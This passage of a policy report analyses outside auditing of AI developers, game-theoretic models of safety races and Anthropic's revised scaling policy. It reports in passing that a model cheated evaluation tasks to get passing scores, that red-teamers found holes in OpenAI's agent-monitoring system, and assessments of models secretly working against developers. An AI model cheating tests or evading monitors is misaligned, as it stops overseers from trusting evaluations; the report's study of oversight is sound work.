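| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI approves which staff it can talk to |
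| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, including during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run only; a wider assessment of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on models used only in-house |

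OpenAI's programme gives credible researchers access to unreleased models and training data, but it falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so a worried employee might well decide to keep quiet.

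Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. This offers some protection against a cover-up, but readers still wouldn't know what the employees said.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other staff. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had fired, had been its technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning.

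What the assessors examine matters more for enforcing commitments than how many systems they can access. OpenAI's four projects evaluate models and tests from inside the company. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce's proposed follow-up in early 2027 would come closer to an audit, because OpenAI intends to explain how test results affect its release decisions. METR can already report on Anthropic's practices, so it could choose to investigate a broken commitment there.

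### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor with excellent access can still be reluctant to report bad news. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own reviewers, and the evaluators need the companies' permission to work there. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though developers have given it access and free use of their models, according to its *Featured Research*. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the offer down, but a firm that a developer might buy is poorly placed to judge that developer.

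Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiner. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much this difference could matter.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) describe the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Gujarat required certain factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a client. Working with the regulator, the researchers took 473 factories and left about half of them under this system. For the others, they changed four things over two years:

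1. They assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. They paid the auditors a flat fee from a central fund.
3. They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were accurate.

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report that a factory met the standard when it didn't. Even auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so more honest auditors can't be the only reason for the improvement.

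The factories with reformed audits also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. That is modest compared with the differences between factories, but the heaviest polluters cut the most. Because the researchers changed several things at once, we can't tell how much random assignment alone would have achieved.

| Feature | Reformed audits in Gujarat | US arrangements in December 2026 |
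|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | A central fund, at a flat rate | The developer, under the accord; METR takes no fee |
| Who checks the auditor's work | Engineers who repeat a sample of measurements | Nobody |
| Reward for accuracy | Extra pay in the second year | None |
| Who receives the findings | The state regulator | The developer's board; for some embedded evaluators, also the public |

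Under the American arrangements, some evaluators can publish their findings and complain publicly about redactions, a strength that appears only in the table's last row. METR is also under less financial pressure than an auditor in Gujarat who needed the next fee, because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It has published reports of weaknesses in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring. But a developer could replace METR with a more lenient evaluator, and the auditors that the six companies hire under the accord may be commercial firms with other business to protect.

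The signatories could copy much of the Gujarat system without waiting for a law. They could pay into a common fund and let a body they don't control assign auditors from a list of qualified organisations, excluding any with a conflict of interest. A second team could repeat part of each audit. The shortage of qualified auditors would make the assignment less random than in Gujarat. Developers would also worry about one auditor learning several companies' secrets, but strict separation between teams, which METR already practises at Anthropic, would reduce that risk.

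According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI wants its assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish. This is sensible for a flaw that attackers could exploit. But if the problem is a broken commitment, a long delay could mean the public learns of it only after the company has released the model.

### What an auditor could measure

The engineers in Gujarat could check an auditor's reading because everyone agreed on how to measure soot and what the legal limit was. AI developers have no comparable agreement, even about some of the best-known tests.

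On 26 June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It included an estimate of the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol sometimes cheated by getting a passing score without doing the task as intended. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. A third way of treating the cheating gave about 71 hours. METR didn't consider the results robust.

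A developer might promise extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, or one working week. Sol would be far below that threshold if cheating counted as failure, and far above it if cheating counted as success. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a customer who wants the work done properly, but it can understate what the model can do, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to complete it honestly. Counting cheating as success can overstate what the model can do.

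If a developer chose its scoring method after seeing the results, it could pick one that let it avoid extra safeguards, and an auditor would have no clear basis for reporting a breach. To prevent this, the developer would have to set the tasks, how cheating is treated, the computing power and the model version before the test. Comparing two developers would also require both to use the same rules.

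The volume of evidence is another problem. After the Hugging Face break-in, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Auditors who rely on AI to read a company's logs will also need time to check the AI's work.

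Some controls are easier to examine. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. An auditor could standardise this exercise by staging the same forbidden actions at every company and counting how many each company's monitors caught. A second team could repeat a sample of the tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

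Auditors can check other commitments without running any tests. An auditor with access to a company's records could find out whether staff were using a model widely before outside testers had finished with it by comparing the date wide internal use began with the date outside testing ended. OpenAI has disclosed one case in which this happened.

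## When does competition lower safety standards, and when can a commitment stop it?

An auditor makes a broken commitment more likely to be discovered. Whether this leads a developer to keep its commitment depends on what it would gain by breaking it, which depends on what its rivals do. Economists analyse such choices with game theory. They give each player a payoff for each outcome, a number for how good that outcome is for the player, and work out what each player would do in its own interest.

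### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers each choose to be careful or fast, without knowing what the other will choose. A careful developer finishes its tests and safeguards before it releases a model, and a fast one skips some of them. The table shows one developer's payoffs, and the other faces the same ones. The numbers here and in the variations below are illustrative.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
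|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 3 | 0 |
| Developer is fast | 4 | 1 |

A developer gains one point by going fast, whatever its rival does. Its payoff rises from 3 to 4 if the rival is careful, because it reaches customers first, and from 0 to 1 if the rival also goes fast. Both developers therefore go fast and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by being careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the simplest form of a race to the bottom.

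An unenforced promise to be careful doesn't change these numbers. After both developers sign, each still gains a point by going fast and knows the other does too, so the commitment has no effect.

A sanction does change the developer's payoffs. Suppose a developer that breaks the commitment has a probability *p* of being caught and then loses *s* points. Going fast still gains only 1 point but now loses an average of *p* × *s*, so being careful is the better choice once *p* × *s* exceeds 1. If *p* is 0.25, the sanction has to exceed 4 points, the full value of winning the race. If better auditing raised *p* to 0.5, any sanction above 2 would be enough. Detection matters even more while the sanctions for breaking the existing joint commitments are uncertain.

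Mistaken accusations make a sanction less effective. If an auditor catches 25% of fast developers but wrongly accuses 5% of careful ones, being careful reduces the chance of a sanction by only 20 percentage points, so the sanction has to be more than five times the gain from moving fast. Such mistakes are a realistic worry, since even METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted cheating.

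### When going fast also hurts the winner

Drug companies gain by reaching the market early, yet competition doesn't generally lower their safety standards. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) suggests that this is because regulators, courts and customers already make drug companies pay for unsafe products. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, expected these pressures to be weaker for AI, partly because customers can't easily judge how safe a model is and partly because much of the harm would fall on people other than the customer.

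But if going fast against a careful rival has a one-in-two chance of causing a disaster that wipes out the winner's gains, the winner's average payoff falls from 4 to 2. A loss of public trust could have a similar effect. Being careful is then the best response to a careful rival, because it gives a payoff of 3, but going fast is still the best response to a fast one. The outcomes where both developers are careful and where both go fast are therefore stable, since neither developer can do better by changing course alone.

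A developer's best choice now depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to be careful. If *q* is that probability, being careful yields 3*q* on average, and going fast yields 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Being careful is better when *q* is above one half. In this game a commitment can work without any sanction if it convinces each developer that the other will probably be careful, because keeping the commitment is then in each developer's own interest.

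Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation more likely. One is trust, which is *q* in this game. The other four concern the payoffs, and improving any of them lowers how much trust a developer needs to cooperate.

| Condition | Example of a change to the second game | Trust needed before being careful pays |
|---|---|---|
| None changed | None | Above 1/2 |
| More to gain when both are careful | 3 becomes 4 | Above 1/3 |
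| Less to lose by being the only careful one | 0 becomes 0.5 | Above 1/3 |
| Less to gain by exploiting a careful rival | 2 becomes 1 | Above 1/3 |
| More to lose when both are fast | 1 becomes 0.5 | Above 1/3 |

If a government bought only from careful developers, a developer would lose less by being the only careful one, because it would still have some customers. In the first game, by contrast, no amount of trust is enough to make a developer careful, because it does better by going fast even when it is certain its rival will be careful.

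It's hard to tell which of the two games frontier developers are playing. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. The exchange appears in *Racing to Ruin*, a paper by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026).

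Hassabis's answer fits the second game, because in the first a developer would press ahead if it knew its rivals would hold back. Amodei's concern about enforcement fits either the first game or the second when developers trust each other too little. But neither answer is strong evidence of which game they are in, because even a developer that planned to race would benefit if its rivals believed it would be careful.

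### The problem of signing first

Even a commitment with an effective sanction may attract no signatories. Suppose that in the first game a sanction forces anyone who signs to be careful. If both developers sign, each gets 3. If only one signs, the other goes fast and gets 4, while the signatory gets 0. If neither signs, both go fast and each gets 1. Each developer therefore does better by staying out, whether its rival signs (4 instead of 3) or not (1 instead of 0).

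A commitment that takes effect only when everyone has signed removes this problem. If the rival doesn't sign, the signatory isn't bound and gets 1, just as if it hadn't signed. If the rival signs too, both get 3. Signing therefore can't leave a developer worse off. The sanction is still necessary, because each developer would gain by cheating once the commitment was in force.

The drawback is that a single holdout can block the whole agreement. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only after 44 named states have ratified it, and in 2025 several still hadn't. Developers could require fewer signatures, for example only from those with the most computing power, but the signatories would then face competition from everyone else. Anthropic told investors that it would slow down only if the whole industry did. That statement is conditional in the same way, but it isn't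 an agreement that a rival could sign.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a commitment that is both conditional and enforced. The model has a population of 100 developers, who tend to copy strategies that have done well rather than calculate the best response, so successful strategies spread. In each race, a safe developer pays for precautions in every round and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one skips them and moves at speed 1.5. The winner gets a large prize, but an unsafe winner may cause a disaster and lose everything.

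In the model, developers at these speeds face a dilemma when the probability of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. They would do better if all of them were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads. Han and colleagues then let each pair of developers agree to be safe before they start. The agreement takes effect only if both accept it, and a developer that breaks it can lose speed as a punishment.

The results depended on the punishment. When the wronged developer could cut a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 with little harm to itself, developers that kept their commitments and punished cheats became dominant across the lower part of the dilemma range. When punishing slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers signed and then raced anyway. Punishment by an outside institution worked about as well as punishment by a rival, but was less effective at half strength. In practice, cutting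 a developer's speed by two-thirds would mean something like a forced halt to training, which is much harsher than a fine or bad publicity.

Han and colleagues also argue against punishing unsafe developers that never signed, because when the risk is low, punishment suppresses innovation that benefits everyone. That conclusion depends on who is harmed in a disaster. In the group's original model, *To regulate or not* (2019), only the unsafe developer is harmed, so even a 30% chance of disaster can be worth taking. If a disaster would mainly harm the public, the level of risk worth taking would be much lower, and there would be a better case for rules that also cover developers that refuse to sign.

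### When developers can respond to each other

Frontier developers make this choice repeatedly. They release new models several times a year, so each can react to what its rivals did last time. In the first game, suppose both developers are careful until one goes fast, and then both go fast in every later round. A developer that breaks the commitment gains one point now and loses two in each round that follows. It does at least as well by staying careful if, after each round, the chance of another is at least one in three.

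This threat works only if the rival detects a breach quickly. If the cheat can go fast for two rounds before its rival notices, the chance of another round must be at least 58% for the threat to work. If it can do so for four rounds, the chance must be at least 76%. Askell and colleagues add that very rapid progress in AI would make the race more like a single round, because a developer that pulled far enough ahead would no longer need to fear retaliation.

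*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this kind of rivalry without fixed rounds. Two developers can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily in the background. Whenever the more capable developer gets ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both developers' profits. The paper examines when the two would race at full speed and when they would advance only as fast as safety research does.

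The answer depends on how the risk compares with the profits from racing. In one of their examples, safety research advances at half of the developers' maximum speed. A developer's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. This gives two cut-offs for the rate at which disaster strikes:

- **Below 0.5**, pacing together can't last. Racing together raises both developers' profits by enough to outweigh the risk.
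- **Between 0.5 and 1**, both racing and pacing are stable, as in the second game. The developers would earn more by pacing, but each would still race against a rival that always races.
- **Above 1**, pacing is stable and constant racing isn't. The danger is great enough that a developer gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't.

In the middle range, a developer may lose little by slowing down alone. In the paper's example, a developer with a slight lead earns about 1.5% less by slowing until a constantly racing rival catches up than by continuing to race. That loss is still enough to make a purely self-interested developer race. Faster progress in safety research lowers both cut-offs, which makes pacing easier to sustain. Sharing safety research could therefore help a commitment hold as well as make models safer.

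Pacing is harder to sustain when developers can hide their progress. Companies often use an AI system internally before releasing it, and in one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals see a developer's progress only after such a delay. A developer that cheats can use the delay to build a lead. In most of the middle range, pacing breaks down once the delay exceeds a certain length, but above the upper cut-off it holds however long the delay is. A commitment that covers only public releases, like the 2023 White House promises on testing and reporting, doesn't let rivals see a developer's progress during the delay.

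However, not every improvement in monitoring helps. In *Racing to Ruin*, developers that stop can't restart, and each learns only after a delay that the other has stopped. If the delay is very long, both may race until disaster, because neither expects its rival to notice a stop and respond in time. If it is shorter, each would prefer to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped.

Developers in that model may also suspect that their rival would never stop. They always race when trust is low and almost certainly stop when it is high. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can at first make stopping together unstable, because a developer loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first. Stopping together becomes stable again only when detection is faster still. A partly built monitoring system could therefore encourage developers to wait for each other.

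### Whether rivals should know each other's capabilities

An older model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), seems to support the opposite conclusion about transparency. In it, several developers race to build a single very powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between zero and a fixed maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, it has a 70% chance of succeeding and otherwise causes a disaster.

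The model also includes enmity, which is how much each developer minds losing. At full enmity, a developer considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at half enmity, half as bad. The table shows the probability of disaster in three settings, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Setting | No developer knows any capability, even its own | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
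|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers, full enmity, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two developers, half enmity, maximum capability 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five developers, full enmity, maximum capability 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, knowing about capabilities can increase the risk of disaster because developers can work out when cutting safety would help them win. If everyone's capability is public, the leader keeps only as much safety as it can without losing its lead. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.25 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.25 and has a 75% chance of causing a disaster. A developer that doesn't know where it stands has less reason to take such a risk. But the second row shows that once each developer knows its own capability, making all developers' capabilities public can reduce the risk.

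Armstrong and colleagues' result is a reason to be careful about disclosing capabilities, but it does not cover disclosing precautions. A system card can reveal both, since test scores show rivals how close they are and the results on safeguards show whether the developer is taking precautions. In the second game, knowing that a rival is careful makes care worthwhile. A developer could publish how well it followed its safety framework and show the detailed scores of unreleased models only to outside evaluators. This would not fully separate the two kinds of information, because announcing that a model has crossed a threshold also reveals something about its capability.

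The two papers disagree about hidden capabilities mainly because they model different kinds of race. In Armstrong and colleagues' paper, developers choose their level of safety once and can't punish anyone afterwards, so information only helps them decide how much safety to cut. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, information also lets a developer respond when another cheats. Frontier developers have competed through a long series of AI models, which is closer to the second case. Armstrong and colleagues' paper would become more relevant if a developer came to believe that its next AI model would decide the race.

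### More than two developers

Trust becomes harder to sustain as the number of developers grows. Suppose that, in the second game, being careful is the better choice only if every rival is careful, and that rivals decide independently. With one rival, a developer needs to be more than 50% sure that the rival will be careful. With two, it needs to be about 71% sure of each, and with eight, about 92%. The Future of Life Institute's index covers nine leading developers, so each has eight rivals in the index alone.

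Several formal models avoid this problem by having only two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race between the United States and China, lists the two-player setup among its limitations because private companies and smaller states may also be involved. Han and colleagues report that most results of their original race model hold with more participants. The exception is the range of risk in which developers choose safety without outside pressure, which disappears as the number of participants grows.

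*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much one careful developer out of three can achieve. Each developer decides what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. All three lose if any one causes a catastrophe, but whoever gets ahead has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. The table shows the results for the dangerous period after AI can automate software engineering for AI research but before it surpasses human scientists in every field.

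| What the three developers do | Computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All race | 50% each | 75% |
| One follows the common rule alone | 0.06% for that developer, 35% for each rival | 57% |
| All follow a common rule that maximises their joint payoff | 0.06% each | 6% |

Gan finds that a developer acting alone achieves only 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring. Its rivals slow down somewhat, but they keep competing with each other. Gan also finds that a voluntary pledge to follow the common rule wouldn't hold, because each developer would gain by speeding up again.

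The US Joint Commitment of September 2026 requires audits of safety controls but sets no limit on speed. Gan tests the effect of raising the share of computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%. When the developers race, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. It would fall further if they didn't respond to the extra safety by racing faster. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety effort reduces the probability to 4%.

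These figures depend on the 75% input, which Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they aren't forecasts. With an input of 25%, the common rule lowers the probability to about 4%, a much smaller gain. The developers in the model also choose one fixed share of computing power, so they can't punish a rival that breaks a pledge, which makes the pledge's failure less surprising. Gan acknowledges that strategies that change over time could alter the results.

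Fudenberg and Koh's model allows for retaliation but includes only two developers. Frontier AI involves several developers, retaliation and hidden conduct, and none of these models combines all three. Their numerical results are therefore less useful than whether those results rise or fall when one condition changes.

### Whether developers agree on the payoffs

The examples so far assume that both developers know which game they are playing, but in practice they may disagree about how dangerous it is to go fast. The payoff of 4 for beating a careful rival falls below 3 only if the chance of a disaster that wipes out the payoff exceeds 25%. A developer that puts the chance at 50% is in the second game, while one that puts it at 10% values winning at 3.6 and will go fast. If the more worried developer knows this, its best response is to go fast as well. One confident developer can therefore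 start a race that its rival would have preferred to avoid.

A published risk assessment could help if it persuaded the confident developer that the danger was greater than it had thought, but an assessment that found little danger could have the opposite effect. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that supporters of racing misjudge the payoffs in another way. They treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, but they may overestimate what the winner gets, and they neglect that their own racing may make an opponent more likely to race.

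People may not weigh payoffs this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but also added to a risk to the player, which was capped at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a later study that had language models play this kind of race, gives the rules in more detail. A safe choice moves a player forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one, so players can't plan for a last round. A player whose accumulated risk leads to a disaster loses everything it has earned.

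The experimenters concluded that unsafe choices came from early habits, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind, as well as a taste for risk. The participants weren't companies with boards and investors, so this is weak evidence about what a frontier developer would do. But it suggests that a commitment may be most fragile just after a signatory loses its lead, even if the payoffs haven't changed.

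Developers' payoffs also leave out most of the harm to other people. In the lowest range of risk in Fudenberg and Koh's model, both developers earn more by racing together than by pacing themselves, because they count only their own lost profit from a disaster. They therefore have no reason to want a commitment, even if the public would prefer slower progress with less risk. The people exposed to the risk would have to change the developers' payoffs through liability, regulation or what they are willing to buy.

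## Have the commitments held under competition?

In theory, a developer that has promised to be careful has a strong reason to give up the promise if its rivals race ahead. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to pause and named competition as a reason. But later that year OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their own training, and OpenAI shelved a new model, although no agreement bound their rivals to do the same. These cases are hard to interpret, because a developer can weaken a promise for reasons other than competition, and a decision to hold back a model may have nothing to do with a promise.

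### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in September 2023 as a set of promises that if a model reached a certain capability, the company would have a matching set of safeguards in place, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic wrote in the original commitment, quoted by PC Gamer, that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

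By version 2.2, in May 2025, Anthropic had spelled out what it would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready. It could use quicker substitutes that gave the same assurance. If it had none, it would replace the model with a weaker one or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. If a model needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic also promised not to train anything as capable until that security was in place: "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

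Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without this general promise. Instead, Anthropic describes three situations in which its conduct will depend on its competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead" |
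| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To delay as needed until its own safeguards reduce risk at least as much as theirs |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make "a significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

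The table has no row for a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards, which is the situation most likely to produce a race to the bottom. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case. It also decides for itself what counts as a significant lead, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

The bar for a "highly capable" model is also high. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that such a model could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that affect international security. The two promises to delay don't apply to less capable models. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but any company can do that without a policy.

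Anthropic removed one threshold as its models were getting close to it. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, Anthropic had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of this level, but added that ruling it out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it removed the threshold and kept only a more distant one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and it added sabotage to the risks that the new policy covers, but it no longer had to give the explanation that the old threshold would have required.

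### Was competition the reason?

Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. It argued in the policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) described two further problems. One was that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. An extensive laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they end. The other was that no single company could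 achieve some of the safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, an American research organisation, called the highest of its security levels "currently not possible".

A developer without rivals would face both problems, but it could wait until a better test or stronger security was possible. Waiting hurts a developer mainly because its competitors don't wait. Competition therefore explains much of the change, even where Anthropic's stated reason is technical.

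However, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while the others continue, "has not yet arisen". It dropped the promise before having to choose between honoring it and keeping up with competitors, so nobody knows what it would have done. It had kept the less demanding promise at the level below, activating its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. These include classifiers, programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop them and that their cost was reasonable.

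The old promise was also weaker than many people believed. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. In October 2024 it widened the exception, saying it might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach a threshold without equivalent safeguards. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals didn't match them, whereas under version 3.0 it starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

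Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, took significant responsibility for the change. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that it had been easy to get the mistaken impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast" under the old policy, and that the company was responsible for this. A critic replied under the post that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding in this way, and had called it an explicit commitment that he should hold Anthropic to. If his account is right, the employees gave outsiders an assurance that the policy's text didn't support.

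Other critics worried about the effect on later promises. Thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't. Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. They thought a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, while a report in which a company admits to unacceptable risk and then justifies releasing the model would get much less attention.

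Williams and Freund nonetheless came to see the change more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also valued its new duty to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering some models used only in-house. The trade is reasonable if Anthropic would have broken the old promise anyway, but bad if that promise would have given staff a way to stop a dangerous release.

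### The case against pausing alone

If a careful developer stops, its customers and researchers can move to a less careful one, which may then build the next dangerous model. This is the best argument for what Anthropic did, but its strength depends on how long the pause would last. A developer that stops for two weeks to repair its security gives up far less than one that waits years for protection against foreign intelligence agencies. Stopping alone may also still reduce the risk. In Gan's model of three developers, one that followed the common rule alone lowered the probability of catastrophe, though much less than all three would together.

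More seriously, every developer can use the same argument. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each believe that they are the careful one, each can refuse to pause because of the other two. All three would then keep racing, each believing that its participation helps safety.

The argument also implies that a developer should work hard for rules that bind everyone. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic's efforts to secure regulation in early 2026 fell short of what its own reasoning required, though they recognised that the political climate was difficult. A company's offer to slow down under a common rule is more convincing if the company spends money and uses its political influence to get that rule adopted.

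### What the others say about their rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that critics of this clause included Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute.

The full clause is stricter than that summary. OpenAI must keep its own safeguards "more protective" than the rival's, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety", and share information to support its claim that they are. But because this minimum depends on the rival's safeguards, it can still fall far. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of ten, and OpenAI's scored eight. If a rival released a dangerous model with safeguards that scored three, OpenAI could drop to four and still be more protective, provided it judged that overall risk would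 not rise meaningfully.

Competitors also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. OpenAI has its Safety Advisory Group consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the danger that other companies' models already pose, when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient. This is part of the ordinary procedure, so it doesn't require a public announcement as the special clause does. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major releases, but readers may not be able to tell how much competitors' conduct influenced each decision.

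Google DeepMind's condition is broader than OpenAI's. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it described certain safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if every relevant developer adopted them. It said its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind could therefore cite the absence of an industry standard as a reason not to adopt them, whereas OpenAI would need to identify a particular rival's dangerous system. Google DeepMind also didn't promise, as OpenAI did, to remain more careful than the least careful developer.

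The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index treated such conditions as part of a general retreat. The Future of Life Institute said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. The index's expert reviewers said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

The panel's finding is clearest for Anthropic, because anyone can compare its old and new texts. It is less clear for OpenAI, which kept its rule on halting development at the Critical level but added conditions and left itself room for judgement. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several panel members share the institute's concerns about catastrophic risk. That might affect how harshly they judged the changes, but Anthropic's wording did change.

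### Whether there has been a race to the top

Anthropic hoped that its policy would start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy one another's safeguards. In September 2023, only Anthropic had published a safety framework; by December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with one. Anthropic credits its example for the frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted soon after its own, and says that some companies have also built classifiers like Anthropic's to block help with biological weapons.

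OpenAI plausibly imitated Anthropic, since it published its framework in December 2023, before any joint commitment required one. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit, so imitation is harder to separate from government pressure in its case. Most of the later frameworks came from companies that had promised at Seoul to write one. METR also deserves some credit, because it proposed the idea before Anthropic tried it.

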